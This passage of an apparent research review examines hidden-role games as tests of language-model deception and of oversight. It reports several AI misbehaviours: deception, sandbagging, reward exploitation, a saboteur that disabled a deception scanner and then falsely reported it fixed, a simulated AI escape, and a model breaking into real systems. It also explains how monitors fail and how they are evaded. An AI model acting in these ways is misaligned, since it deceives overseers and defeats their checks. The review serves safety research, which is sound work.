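The next table separates the side that must find the hidden players from the side that must stay hidden, across all six games. The model's training included no games with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
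| Hiding, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Slightly more than half of the model's total improvement against Gemma came on the finding side. Against the unfamiliar opponent, the finding side accounted for about 70% of the improvement, and reinforcement learning did not improve the model's play on the hiding side. The model seems to have learned to deceive Gemma in particular, but to find hidden players more generally. The share of votes that landed on a hidden player also rose, from 41% to 82% in the practised games and from 38% to 64% in the new ones.

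The rise to 54% in the new games is less impressive as evidence of detection, because 110 of the model's roughly 196 wins in these 360 games came from two hiding roles, the spies in Resistance and the Chameleon. It won only 36% of the other 240 games. The 54% is also the main run's best result. When He and colleagues repeated the same training, the win rate in new games was 38% at the same point, slightly worse than after imitation alone. Ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 46% after 240 updates, so a gain of about 6 points from reinforcement learning is more realistic than 15.

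Detection held up better than deception when training went on too long. After another 60 updates, the model's wins in those two hiding roles fell from 110 to 67, but about 65% of its votes in the new games still went to a hidden player.

Models can learn to find a hidden player without learning to detect lies. In Werewolf, seers learned to announce what they had found out at night in more of their speeches (63%, up from 35%), and villagers learned to vote together. In one game, the seer complains that two players are targeting a villager called Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeat the accusation word for word and vote out a werewolf. They work well as a team, but a werewolf who made the first accusation might have led them just as easily.

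The villagers in these tests were also all copies of one model, so they may have voted out players who did not sound like them, as Grok sometimes did in *Carrot-Parsnip*. The gains against Qwen3.8-27B show that the model had not merely memorised Gemma's habits, but they do not rule out this shortcut. Replacing some of the villagers with other models would test for it.

### Teaching tactics and reasoning

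*AVCORP* takes a more direct approach by teaching a detector with worked examples of detection. The researchers built 250 games of Avalon containing 5,000 statements and labelled 4,000 of the statements with one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or outright lying. For each round, the data also include the reasoning of a good player called the Investigator, who weighs the case for and against every other player, rates its suspicion of each, and names suspects. GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of this reasoning without knowing the roles, and another model chose the better one, usually the version written with recursive contemplation.

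The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The best version, which learned the tactic labels as well as the reasoning, named both deceivers and nobody else in 18 games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18 right, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14, while guessing would get about four. With only 25 games, these differences are too small to rank the trained detector against the larger models, but it did about as well as they did despite its small size.

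It had an advantage, though, because its test games came from the same source as its training games. Language models wrote nearly all the dialogue to fit assigned tactics, and several groups of tactics belong to only one side. Good players are never assigned gaslighting, for example. A detector that learns how GPT-5.2 writes each tactic therefore learns much of what it needs to identify the roles. The votes follow artificial rules too. A deceiver who is not on the proposed team never votes against it if the other deceiver is on it, whereas good players often vote against suspicious teams.

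The gains mostly disappear in games between people, which are a better test. In 20 human games of Avalon, the best detector named exactly the right pair in 7, compared with 4 before training. Versions that learned only the reasoning did so in an average of 6 to 9 games, compared with 8 before training.

Every trained version did improve on F1 when the researchers scored it after each round of the human games. The scores rose from 0.43 or 0.46 to between 0.53 and 0.60. But a detector that accused all five other players every time would have a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of

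2 × 0.4 × 1/(0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57.

The improvement came mainly from higher recall, so the detectors may largely have improved by accusing more people. On the researchers' own games, by contrast, the best detector's final F1 was 0.88, well above the 0.67 it would have got by accusing everyone. The researchers have not yet tested the detectors on Werewolf or on deception outside games.

### Does the same work produce better deceivers?

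Training models to recognise deception may also teach them to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that AI systems built to deceive in games share training methods and objectives with systems for disinformation and identity theft. It also argues that publishing a technique without controls is enough to let it spread, even if nobody sets out to misuse the research. Cui and colleagues raise a related concern that developers could use their list of verbal cues in Werewolf to remove those cues from future systems.

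One common reply is that researchers cannot measure or reduce deception without first producing it. *QUACK* (2026), which studies a game similar to Among Us, says its purpose is to expose false claims so that others can detect them. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) makes the same case for a system in which models write down lessons from their own games. It concedes, however, that DeepSeek-V3.1 accumulated sophisticated deceptive strategies this way and that someone could use the method to write deceptive prompts for other purposes. The objection concerns what other people might do with the results, so the researchers' good intentions do not answer it.

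Some researchers limit what they build. GRAIL plays only on the good side. *AVCORP* includes no reasoning from a deceiver's point of view, and its list of tactics comes from published theories of deception. Its researchers accept, however, that a model could learn to imitate the labelled examples. Such limits make misuse harder but cannot prevent it, because developers can also use a detector's suspicion ratings to train a deceiver to look less suspicious. Sarkar and colleagues trained their impostors this way, by reversing the sign of the speaking reward.

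A stronger reply would be evidence that a method helps detectors more than deceivers. Wang and colleagues argue this from the win rates for recursive contemplation, but those figures do not add up. The results from He and colleagues are better evidence, because only the finding side's gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new opponent. However, they suspect that training against a wider range of opponents would teach deception that transfers better.

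Their model's behaviour also changed outside the games. He and colleagues tested it as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. After 240 updates of reinforcement learning, it told outright falsehoods in 31% of dialogues, down from 47% after imitation alone. But it concealed or evaded the truth in 45%, up from 27%. Checking its statements against the facts would therefore reveal fewer lies, even though it misled people about as often as before.

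## Assigned lies and a model's own deception

Almost all the deceivers in these games lied because a prompt gave them a hostile role. Safety researchers worry more about strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in somebody to bring about some outcome. The dangerous cases are those where the developers did not intend the outcome. An impostor also tries to cause false beliefs, but its goal comes from the game's rules. Whether findings about impostors apply to a model that deceives for its own ends depends on how much the source of the goal matters.

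### Lying with permission

Smith and colleagues suspect that models often treat test scenarios like a play, where an actor's false lines deceive nobody because the audience knows they are fiction. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but also wrote itself stage directions such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight." This reply would count as dishonest under MASK's scoring, though the model may only have been writing a scene. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the characters MASK had assigned.

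Unlike an actor, an impostor in Among Us really tries to fool the other players, but whoever wrote its prompt approves of this. A model that deceived its own developers would be disobeying them and would have reason to hide its plans from them.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that Among Us requires deception, but argue that it is still a good proxy for how agents might behave when deception would help them achieve their goals in the real world. Their argument is convincing about planning, because an agent concealing a mistake and an impostor concealing a kill both have to keep track of what others know and find a story that fits. It is less convincing about motive, because the game cannot show which goals a model would pursue if nobody gave it any.

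Games are quite good at showing that deceptive behaviour is not a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, not because it wants its owner to believe anything. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing what the victim knows and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Astra's team in Patel's Clocktower game sacrificed a teammate to make the Demon look trustworthy, which is hard to explain as a reflex. A direct test would be to run the same game twice and tell the impostor in only one run that a crewmate saw the kill.

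### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reject the contrast between playing a part and speaking sincerely. They argue that a language model always continues a text as some character would, and that the helpful assistant is one of these characters. In their view, there is no true voice behind the characters, so a model cannot literally intend to deceive, though it can play a character who does.

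They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot may never settle on one. If the user asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. An impostor's secret is more definite because the prompt fixes its role.

If Shanahan and colleagues are right, assigned and chosen deception differ in what brings out a deceptive character, which could be an explicit role, the course of a conversation or further training. They also think that once an agent can affect the world, for instance by sending emails, it hardly matters whether it acts for itself or only plays a character who does. Their account mainly concerns models before developers train them to be assistants, so it may fit current chatbots less well.

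In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a probe for truth to test whether a model internally represents the claims of a character it plays as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and probed claims those figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. On their scale, 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training the model to play these figures raised the scores of their mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, and prompting it to play them also had little effect. They then tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other situations. That training raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

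So a model playing an impostor probably still represents its alibi as false, as a model lying for its own ends might. But a model that training has made malicious may come closer to believing some of its falsehoods, and a detector developed on impostors could miss those falsehoods. The evidence is indirect, because Sturgeon and colleagues measured how the model processed claims in a user's message, not its own lies. They also acknowledge that their probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

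An impostor that lies is also obeying its prompt, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* shows why this could matter for probes. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the reply "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Similar tests varied how likely an answer was and whether it matched a character's beliefs, and each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three. A probe that detects disobedience rather than dishonesty could miss an impostor's lies and still catch a disobedient model's, so its score in a game would be misleading.

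### Strategy guides and game talk

Models have probably read a great deal of advice on how to play Mafia and Among Us, so an impostor that answers one accusation with another may be repeating a standard tactic instead of working out how to mislead anyone. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and a second one based on the "magic circle", a term from game studies for a setting in which players suspend normal social rules. A model that recognises such a setting may behave in ways it would not elsewhere.

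Golechha and Garriga-Alonso agree that models probably know Among Us and the value of deception in it, but reply that their prompts contained only the rules and that each lie has to fit the situation. In one game, an impostor remarks that the orange player went to Weapons and then seemed to disappear. The model could have learned from a strategy guide to cast suspicion on a player who was alone, but it could not have learned that detail from one.

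The origin of a tactic may not matter much for detection, since a borrowed tactic can still fool people. It matters more for claims about how willing a model is to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say their game measures only a model's ability to deceive.

### Letting the players choose sides

LieCraft is a new hidden-role game that tries to measure both. Five players attempt three missions, and before each one, each player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Defectors learn what everyone else chose. A mission has up to five events. In each event, the players pass round a hand of cards and each plays one that helps or harms the mission. They then see the five cards in shuffled order, discuss who played what, and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the cooperators can accuse somebody by majority vote. Defectors earn a bonus if at least three harmful cards per defector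 were played and the cooperators accuse none of them. Five honest players would play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions because of unlucky draws, so a defector can plausibly blame luck.

Olson and colleagues chose the rewards so that defecting should pay. They assumed that cooperators would put the harmful cards down to luck 9% of the time and otherwise accuse a defector, a cooperator or nobody with equal probability. A lone defector then escapes with probability

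1 − 0.91/3 ≈ 0.70.

In the example scoring, defectors get 2 points at the start and 5 for sabotage, while cooperators gain 5 for a correct accusation and lose 5 for a wrong one. The cooperators' gains and losses cancel out on average, so a defector can expect about 0.70 × 5 + 2 = 5.5 points more than a cooperator, not counting points for playing cards. A model that defects may therefore just be trying to win.

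The game keeps the same structure in ten settings. One is a fantasy card game, and eight are more realistic, covering energy, finance, hospitals, insurance, company acquisitions, the military, parenting and policing. In the hospital setting, for example, a defector secretly gives some patients priority. The tenth setting reverses the ethics by having cooperators commit a crime while defectors help undercover police.

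The next table shows how often seven of the 12 models chose to defect, with the eight realistic settings averaged together.

| Model | Fantasy | Realistic settings | Crime (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | under 1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 6% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 13% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 16% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 20% | 19% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 45% | 88% |
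| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 79% | 84% |
| Average of all 12 models | 40% | 25% | 42% |

The objection about the magic circle has some merit. Ten of the 12 models defected more often in the fantasy game than in the realistic settings, though for Llama 3.3 the difference was tiny. Qwen2.5 would appear to deceive readily in a test that used only the fantasy version. But the realistic settings also have more obvious victims, so the models may have been responding to the harm rather than the realism.

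Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Claude never defected in five of the realistic settings and did so in 1% or 2% of missions in the other three. Most of its defections came in the fantasy game or in the crime setting, where defecting meant helping the police.

Defecting also helped players less than the designers had calculated. Claude cooperated in 95% of missions and came first in the overall skill ranking, while Gemini cooperated in only 20% and came second to last. Cooperators in the actual games were probably better at spotting defectors than the designers had assumed.

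### How well the defectors lied

Defectors outscored the cooperators roughly 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. Claude did best, but it defected so rarely that its result comes from perhaps 50 to 70 missions, nearly all of them in two settings.

Gemini was the most accurate accuser. Finding a defector earns more points when there are fewer defectors. If one of the other four players is a defector, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a wrong one loses 1.25, and accusing nobody earns 0.5. Average scores ranged from about 1.1 to 1.7. If every mission had exactly one defector and players always accused somebody, these scores would mean they were right 45% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In this game, models that were better at accusing also tended to be better at sabotage.

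GPT-4o sorted the defectors' successful deceptive remarks into types. Most were attempts to influence the other players or to shift blame. Ten of the 12 models had no outright falsehoods in this breakdown, although according to the paper's abstract, all the models would "outright lie". Blaming an innocent player can also be a lie, but the paper counts it separately.

Olson and colleagues also found a difference between willingness and ability when they tested versions of the open models that had been altered to stop them refusing requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. The altered models were generally worse at achieving their aims, so removing their reluctance did not make them better deceivers.

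LieCraft solves only part of the problem. Its rules are new, but secretly sabotaging missions is also central to Avalon, so a model could still borrow tactics from that game. Players also pick "defector" from a menu, so defecting is still a choice that the rules allow.

### Deception without a hostile role

Casey and colleagues also removed the menu. In Four Bridges, which has no hostile roles, the agent that knew which room was the death room behaved deceptively in 73% of games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

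These figures cover different kinds of behaviour. Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its games, which is deception on almost any definition. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else there. Staying silent is a weaker case of deception, particularly as the prompt told the agent that its knowledge was secret and that it should maximise its score. The researchers classified the agent as making a false statement about a room's safety or about what it knew in only one of the 392 games.

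Small changes to the prompt had large effects, so a single rate of willingness to deceive means little without a description of the situation. When all the agents knew that one of them had inside information, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to zero and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. But the number of games with false statements rose from 1 to 42, mostly because agents denied having the information when others asked. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Opus 5's rate, which fell to 76%. The other models may have regarded the deaths as part of a game.

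The best evidence that assigned and unassigned deception have something in common comes from attempts to prevent them. Casey and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B's activations towards honesty in Four Bridges. As they steered more strongly, deception fell from 86% of games to none. A form of honesty training reduced it to 6%. Both methods had previously suppressed deception by impostors in Among Us, unlike the steering that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried. Perhaps the two kinds of deception share an internal mechanism. But the methods might also make a model more forthcoming in general, which would reduce both kinds even if they had different causes.

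### Showing what a model believes and wants

Even without an assigned role, it can be hard to tell whether a model is being strategic. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. We cannot tell from the summaries alone whether the model planned this to conceal what it was doing or simply acquired a habit of harsher wording.

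Smith and colleagues approach such cases through beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of these, we can often infer the third. An animal that approaches unattended food probably wants to eat it, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and its beliefs can change with the prompt. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. Smith and colleagues think it may have come to believe this, in which case its false answer was not a lie.

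Hidden-role games avoid much of the difficulty of establishing what a deceiver believes and wants. The rules set the impostor's goal, its prompt contains what it knows, and the log records what it did. If an impostor kills another player and then denies it, its actions contradict its words, which is the kind of evidence that Smith and colleagues find most convincing. This evidence establishes the character's beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show what the model would want without the role.

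Some researchers label only what can be observed. *AgentDecept* (2026) bases its labels for falsification, concealment and equivocation on the behaviour of agents that use software tools. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) takes a similar approach and acknowledges that the internal signals it finds predict deceptive behaviour but are not direct evidence of intent. Smith and colleagues consider detecting statements that a model knows to be false, regardless of why it makes them, but this still requires evidence of what the model believes.

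Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little sign that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might say so automatically. The team therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers contradict.

This makes the lies much clearer, but it is partly circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a way of detecting its lie, so the test can include only lies that researchers already know how to expose in some setting. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their deception. A capable deceiver might keep its plan out of its written reasoning.

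Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. Auditors might use a detector as one clue among many, in which case it only has to respond to something that tends to accompany misconduct. To test such a detector, researchers have to show that a model did something wrong, but not what it believed. The more ambitious use is to establish with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal, and Cooney and colleagues think current detectors fall well short of this. An impostor's assigned lies could be useful practice material for the first use even if they differ from strategic deception, but the second requires examples of strategic deception itself.

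### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks may then fail to bring out strategic deception. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to consider this awareness when interpreting its alignment results. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of awareness and adds that the model does not always put it into words.

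A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, but knowing that it is playing a hidden-role game such as Werewolf could make it lie more, because the game permits lying. Casey and colleagues argue that models that suspected an evaluation in Four Bridges would probably deceive less, which would make the 73% an underestimate. They also concede that a model may care less about the consequences of deception in a game, which would make the 73% an overestimate, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

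A model can also be wrong about whether its situation is real. Anthropic describes four incidents in 2026 in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and Claude broke into real systems. A model that mistook real work for a game could similarly deceive real people, even if it would never knowingly deceive anyone outside a game.

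## A player's position and an overseer's position

Catching an impostor in a game differs from overseeing an AI system, even if the impostor lies exactly as a scheming model would. A villager in Werewolf knows how many wolves there are, listens to them talk, and has to vote by the end of the day. An overseer, whether a person or another model, usually has more to read and more time, but less idea of what to look for. The last column of the table shows which way each difference would mislead someone who used a game score to predict success at oversight.

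| Feature | Player in a game | Overseer of an AI system | The game makes detection look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deceivers | Known and fairly large | Unknown and perhaps tiny | Easier |
| Evidence | Talk, votes and a few observed moves | Logs, finished work and repeated tests | Harder |
| Decision | A forced vote with a deadline | Freedom to wait, investigate or clear everyone | Harder |
| Safety of the detector | Deceivers can eliminate it | Usually out of the deceiver's reach | Harder |
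| Type of offence | Laid down by the rules | Possibly one that nobody has thought of | Easier |
| Ability | Often equal to the deceiver's | Possibly much lower than the deceiver's | Easier |

Some of these differences matter much more than others, so they do not simply cancel out. The first alone can change the reliability of a detector's accusations almost a hundredfold.

### When deceivers are rare

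Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags 10% of honest players. In a game of seven players with two deceivers, it flags an average of 1.6 deceivers and 0.5 honest players, so about 76% of its flags are right. If it instead checks 1,000 AI agents, one of which is deceptive, it flags an average of 0.8 deceptive agents and 99.9 honest ones, so only about 0.8% of its flags are right. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag only about one honest agent in 1,250 instead of one in ten.

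Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested software that looks for agents following instructions planted by an attacker, for example in an email. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. But with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If one session in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4%.

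Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven earlier evaluations. Where the test data included both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. A game with two deceivers among seven players has a share of 29%, which is within that range. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about detecting agents that fail at their tasks. In its test data, 87% of runs were failures and precision was at least about 97%. For one of its detectors, precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

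Precision also depends on how many honest cases look suspicious. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the 7.6% figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks changed. Honest villagers try to look innocent, though they don't always succeed, while an honest coding agent that deletes files for a good reason may not try to.

Knowing the number of deceivers also lets players reason by elimination. In the Avalon example with two failed missions, players could conclude that Eve was honest only because they knew there were exactly two deceivers. An overseer who doesn't know how many agents are deceptive can't clear the others after finding two.

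### More evidence and more time

Overseers can partly make up for the rarity of deception by collecting more evidence. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents normally receives the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and their results. The equivalent in Among Us would be letting the crewmates read the impostor's private reasoning, where it often states its plan.

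Overseers can also check a suspect several times. In the illustrative example, the odds that an agent is deceptive start at 1 to 999, and each flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The probability of deception is only 6% after two flags, 34% after three, and 80% after four.

This calculation assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. An honest agent that sounds evasive in one test will probably sound evasive in the next, so a second flag from the same detector adds less evidence than the first. Combining different kinds of evidence should help. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, and finally a human response. But requiring several flags lets more deceivers through. If all four independent checks had to flag an agent, the overseer would catch only 0.8⁴,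 or 41%, of deceivers.

Villagers rarely have such options. In many games, they must vote somebody out on the first day, when they know almost nothing, and they cannot replay the day to see whether a suspect behaves differently. A forced vote therefore makes detectors look worse than they would with time to investigate. It also hides any inability to recognise an innocent group, because the detector always has to accuse somebody. *Carrot-Parsnip* is a rare exception because it includes games without a deceiver.

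### Detectors within the deceiver's reach

Mafiosi can kill the villager who is closest to exposing them. An AI model normally has no such power over its overseer, but it may have some if its work includes maintaining the monitoring software. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic. In one test, a user asked a saboteur to repair a program that kept crashing while scanning AI outputs for signs of deception and self-preservation. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs so that it would find nothing, and reported that the program was fixed.

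Sabotaging an overseer is more like killing the detective in a hidden-role game than deceiving the village. The more of its monitoring a company hands over to its own models, the less safe its overseers are from sabotage compared with players.

### Unfamiliar offences

A crewmate knows what impostors do because the rules describe it. *Hodoscope* (2026) warns that AI judges may not catch kinds of misbehaviour they haven't been primed to recognise. Its monitoring tool doesn't need a list of misbehaviours to look for. It compares groups of agents and flags behaviour that is unusually common in one group, and people then decide whether anything is wrong.

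In this way, the researchers discovered a flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark. Agents could recover the correct code from the project's saved history, which inflated the scores of five models. Werewolf doesn't test this kind of discovery, because villagers know from the start that the night killings are against their interests.

### Weaker overseers in four tasks

Many studies of hidden-role games use copies of one model or models of similar ability, but an important worry about future AI is that overseers will be weaker than the models they check. Engels and colleagues studied this problem using four tasks: Mafia, debate, code review and a simulated crisis. In Mafia, they found that detection improved faster than deception.

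In the debates, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The overseer was a judge who chose between them without having the source material. Stronger judges did better, but on the main set of questions, stronger debaters were no better at thwarting the judge. Since one debater always argues for the correct answer, extra skill may help that side as much as the other.

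In the code review, the overseen model had to hide a flaw in a program that solved a competition problem. The altered program had to pass its original tests, give a wrong answer to an input the model had chosen, and get past the reviewer. Here the overseen models improved faster than the overseers, but this was because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker ones.

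The crisis took place at an imaginary AI company. One model played an AI that tried to escape over five simulated months, another played its monitor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. Stronger models did better as monitors, but mostly no better as the escaping AI. This may partly reflect the narrator's habits, since the narrator had considerable influence on the story. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently borrowed from a character on a chatbot website, was the target of the AI's manipulation in 12% of transcripts.

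| Task | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Code review | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated crisis | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The differences between tasks are a reason not to treat Mafia as a measure of oversight in general. Code review is probably the closest of the four to an overseer's everyday work, and it is the only one where the trend went in the opposite direction.

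### The calculation behind the estimates

The 400-point gap in the last column refers to Chatbot Arena ratings. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of a still stronger one. With *n* steps, each step covers 400/*n* points, and every step has to succeed. The overall probability of success is therefore the product

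*P*(*n*) = ∏ 1/(1 + 10^((*H*ⱼ − *G*ⱼ)/400)),

where *G*ⱼ is the task rating of the overseer at step *j*, and *H*ⱼ is the task rating of the model it oversees. Engels and colleagues read these ratings off the straight lines they had fitted for each task, tried every number of steps from 1 to 20, and kept the best result.

A simple example shows how a chain of overseers can help. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both task ratings, and that the task gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents. An overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent then has a 50% chance of success. If a model halfway between the two serves as an intermediate overseer, each step has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 56% because there are more chances to fail. If overseers had no advantage, direct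 oversight would succeed 9% of the time and a two-step chain only 6%.

The estimates in the table are rough because they extend the fitted lines to a 400-point gap, while the weakest and strongest of the 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested were only 274 points apart. The 51.7% for debate is much higher than the other estimates, but a judge would be right half of the time by tossing a coin.

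The Mafia estimate is also well below the 37.5% or more of games that villagers would win by drawing lots, so the villagers must do worse than a lottery, the lines must ignore the limit on a mafioso's success, or both. An overseer cannot fall back on random choice, because shutting down AI systems at random would rarely remove a deceptive one if few were deceptive.

A more basic problem is that success means something different in the chain, where a model becomes a trusted overseer once the previous overseer has won its game. Villagers who vote out a mafioso have only identified a deceiver. They have not made it trustworthy enough to oversee another model.

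Unlike a game, oversight also has no set end. Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure could mean permanent loss of control, the chance of remaining in control shrinks with every test. Even with a 99% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after about 69 tests.

### Auditing a model with a hidden flaw

Auditing exercises put detectors in a position closer to an overseer's. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and auditors try to discover what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

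Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that attempted the same exercise. It could talk to the model, search the model's training data and examine its internal activations, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Single investigators tended to fixate on their first ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigators. Even this result may overstate the investigator's ability, because the researchers had also used the exercise to develop it.

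Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and then make ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second AI write varied passages for the model to continue.

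The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect. Averaged over all the tools, it found 51.3% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. It found only 22.2% in models that had learned them from example conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups used the same base model and list of behaviours. Most hidden-role games create deceivers only by prompting, so they cannot show whether a detector would work on deceivers created in other ways.

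Letting the investigator steer a suspect model's activations towards honesty did not help either. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

Every model in AuditBench has something hidden in it, so the investigator, like a villager, is looking for something that is certainly there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In the main exercise, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, one team prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, and gave models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

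After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. Declaring every model innocent would have given three correct answers. The odd habits were a major cause of the errors, just as a suspicious-looking bystander can protect the mafiosi. Probes worked better than reading transcripts, but the habits caused false positives with probes too.

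In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to restore its full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

Villagers have no equivalent of this method. They win by identifying the werewolves, whereas an overseer can sometimes correct a model without knowing whether it was deceptive. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

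Treutlein and colleagues' auditor also had to sort five models, three of them saboteurs, and got all five right within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the two innocent models were not designed as decoys. The contrast with the sandbagging exercise suggests that an auditor's success depends heavily on how much effort goes into hiding the deception, though each exercise involved only a few models.

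The saboteurs were still too subtle for the AI auditing agent to catch alone. It generated about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained good evidence against the other two, but this evidence was lost among many examples of milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An overseer therefore benefits from having more evidence than a villager only if the overseer can find the relevant parts.

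### Whether skill in games carries over

No published study appears to have tested whether models that are good at detecting deceivers in hidden-role games are also good at catching misbehaviour elsewhere. Kelly calls the research with Werewolf fundamental to building AI agents that act as reliable safeguards, but gives no evidence that the two skills are linked. He and his colleagues showed that some detection skill carried over to unfamiliar games, which is a much smaller generalisation than carrying over to misbehaviour outside games.

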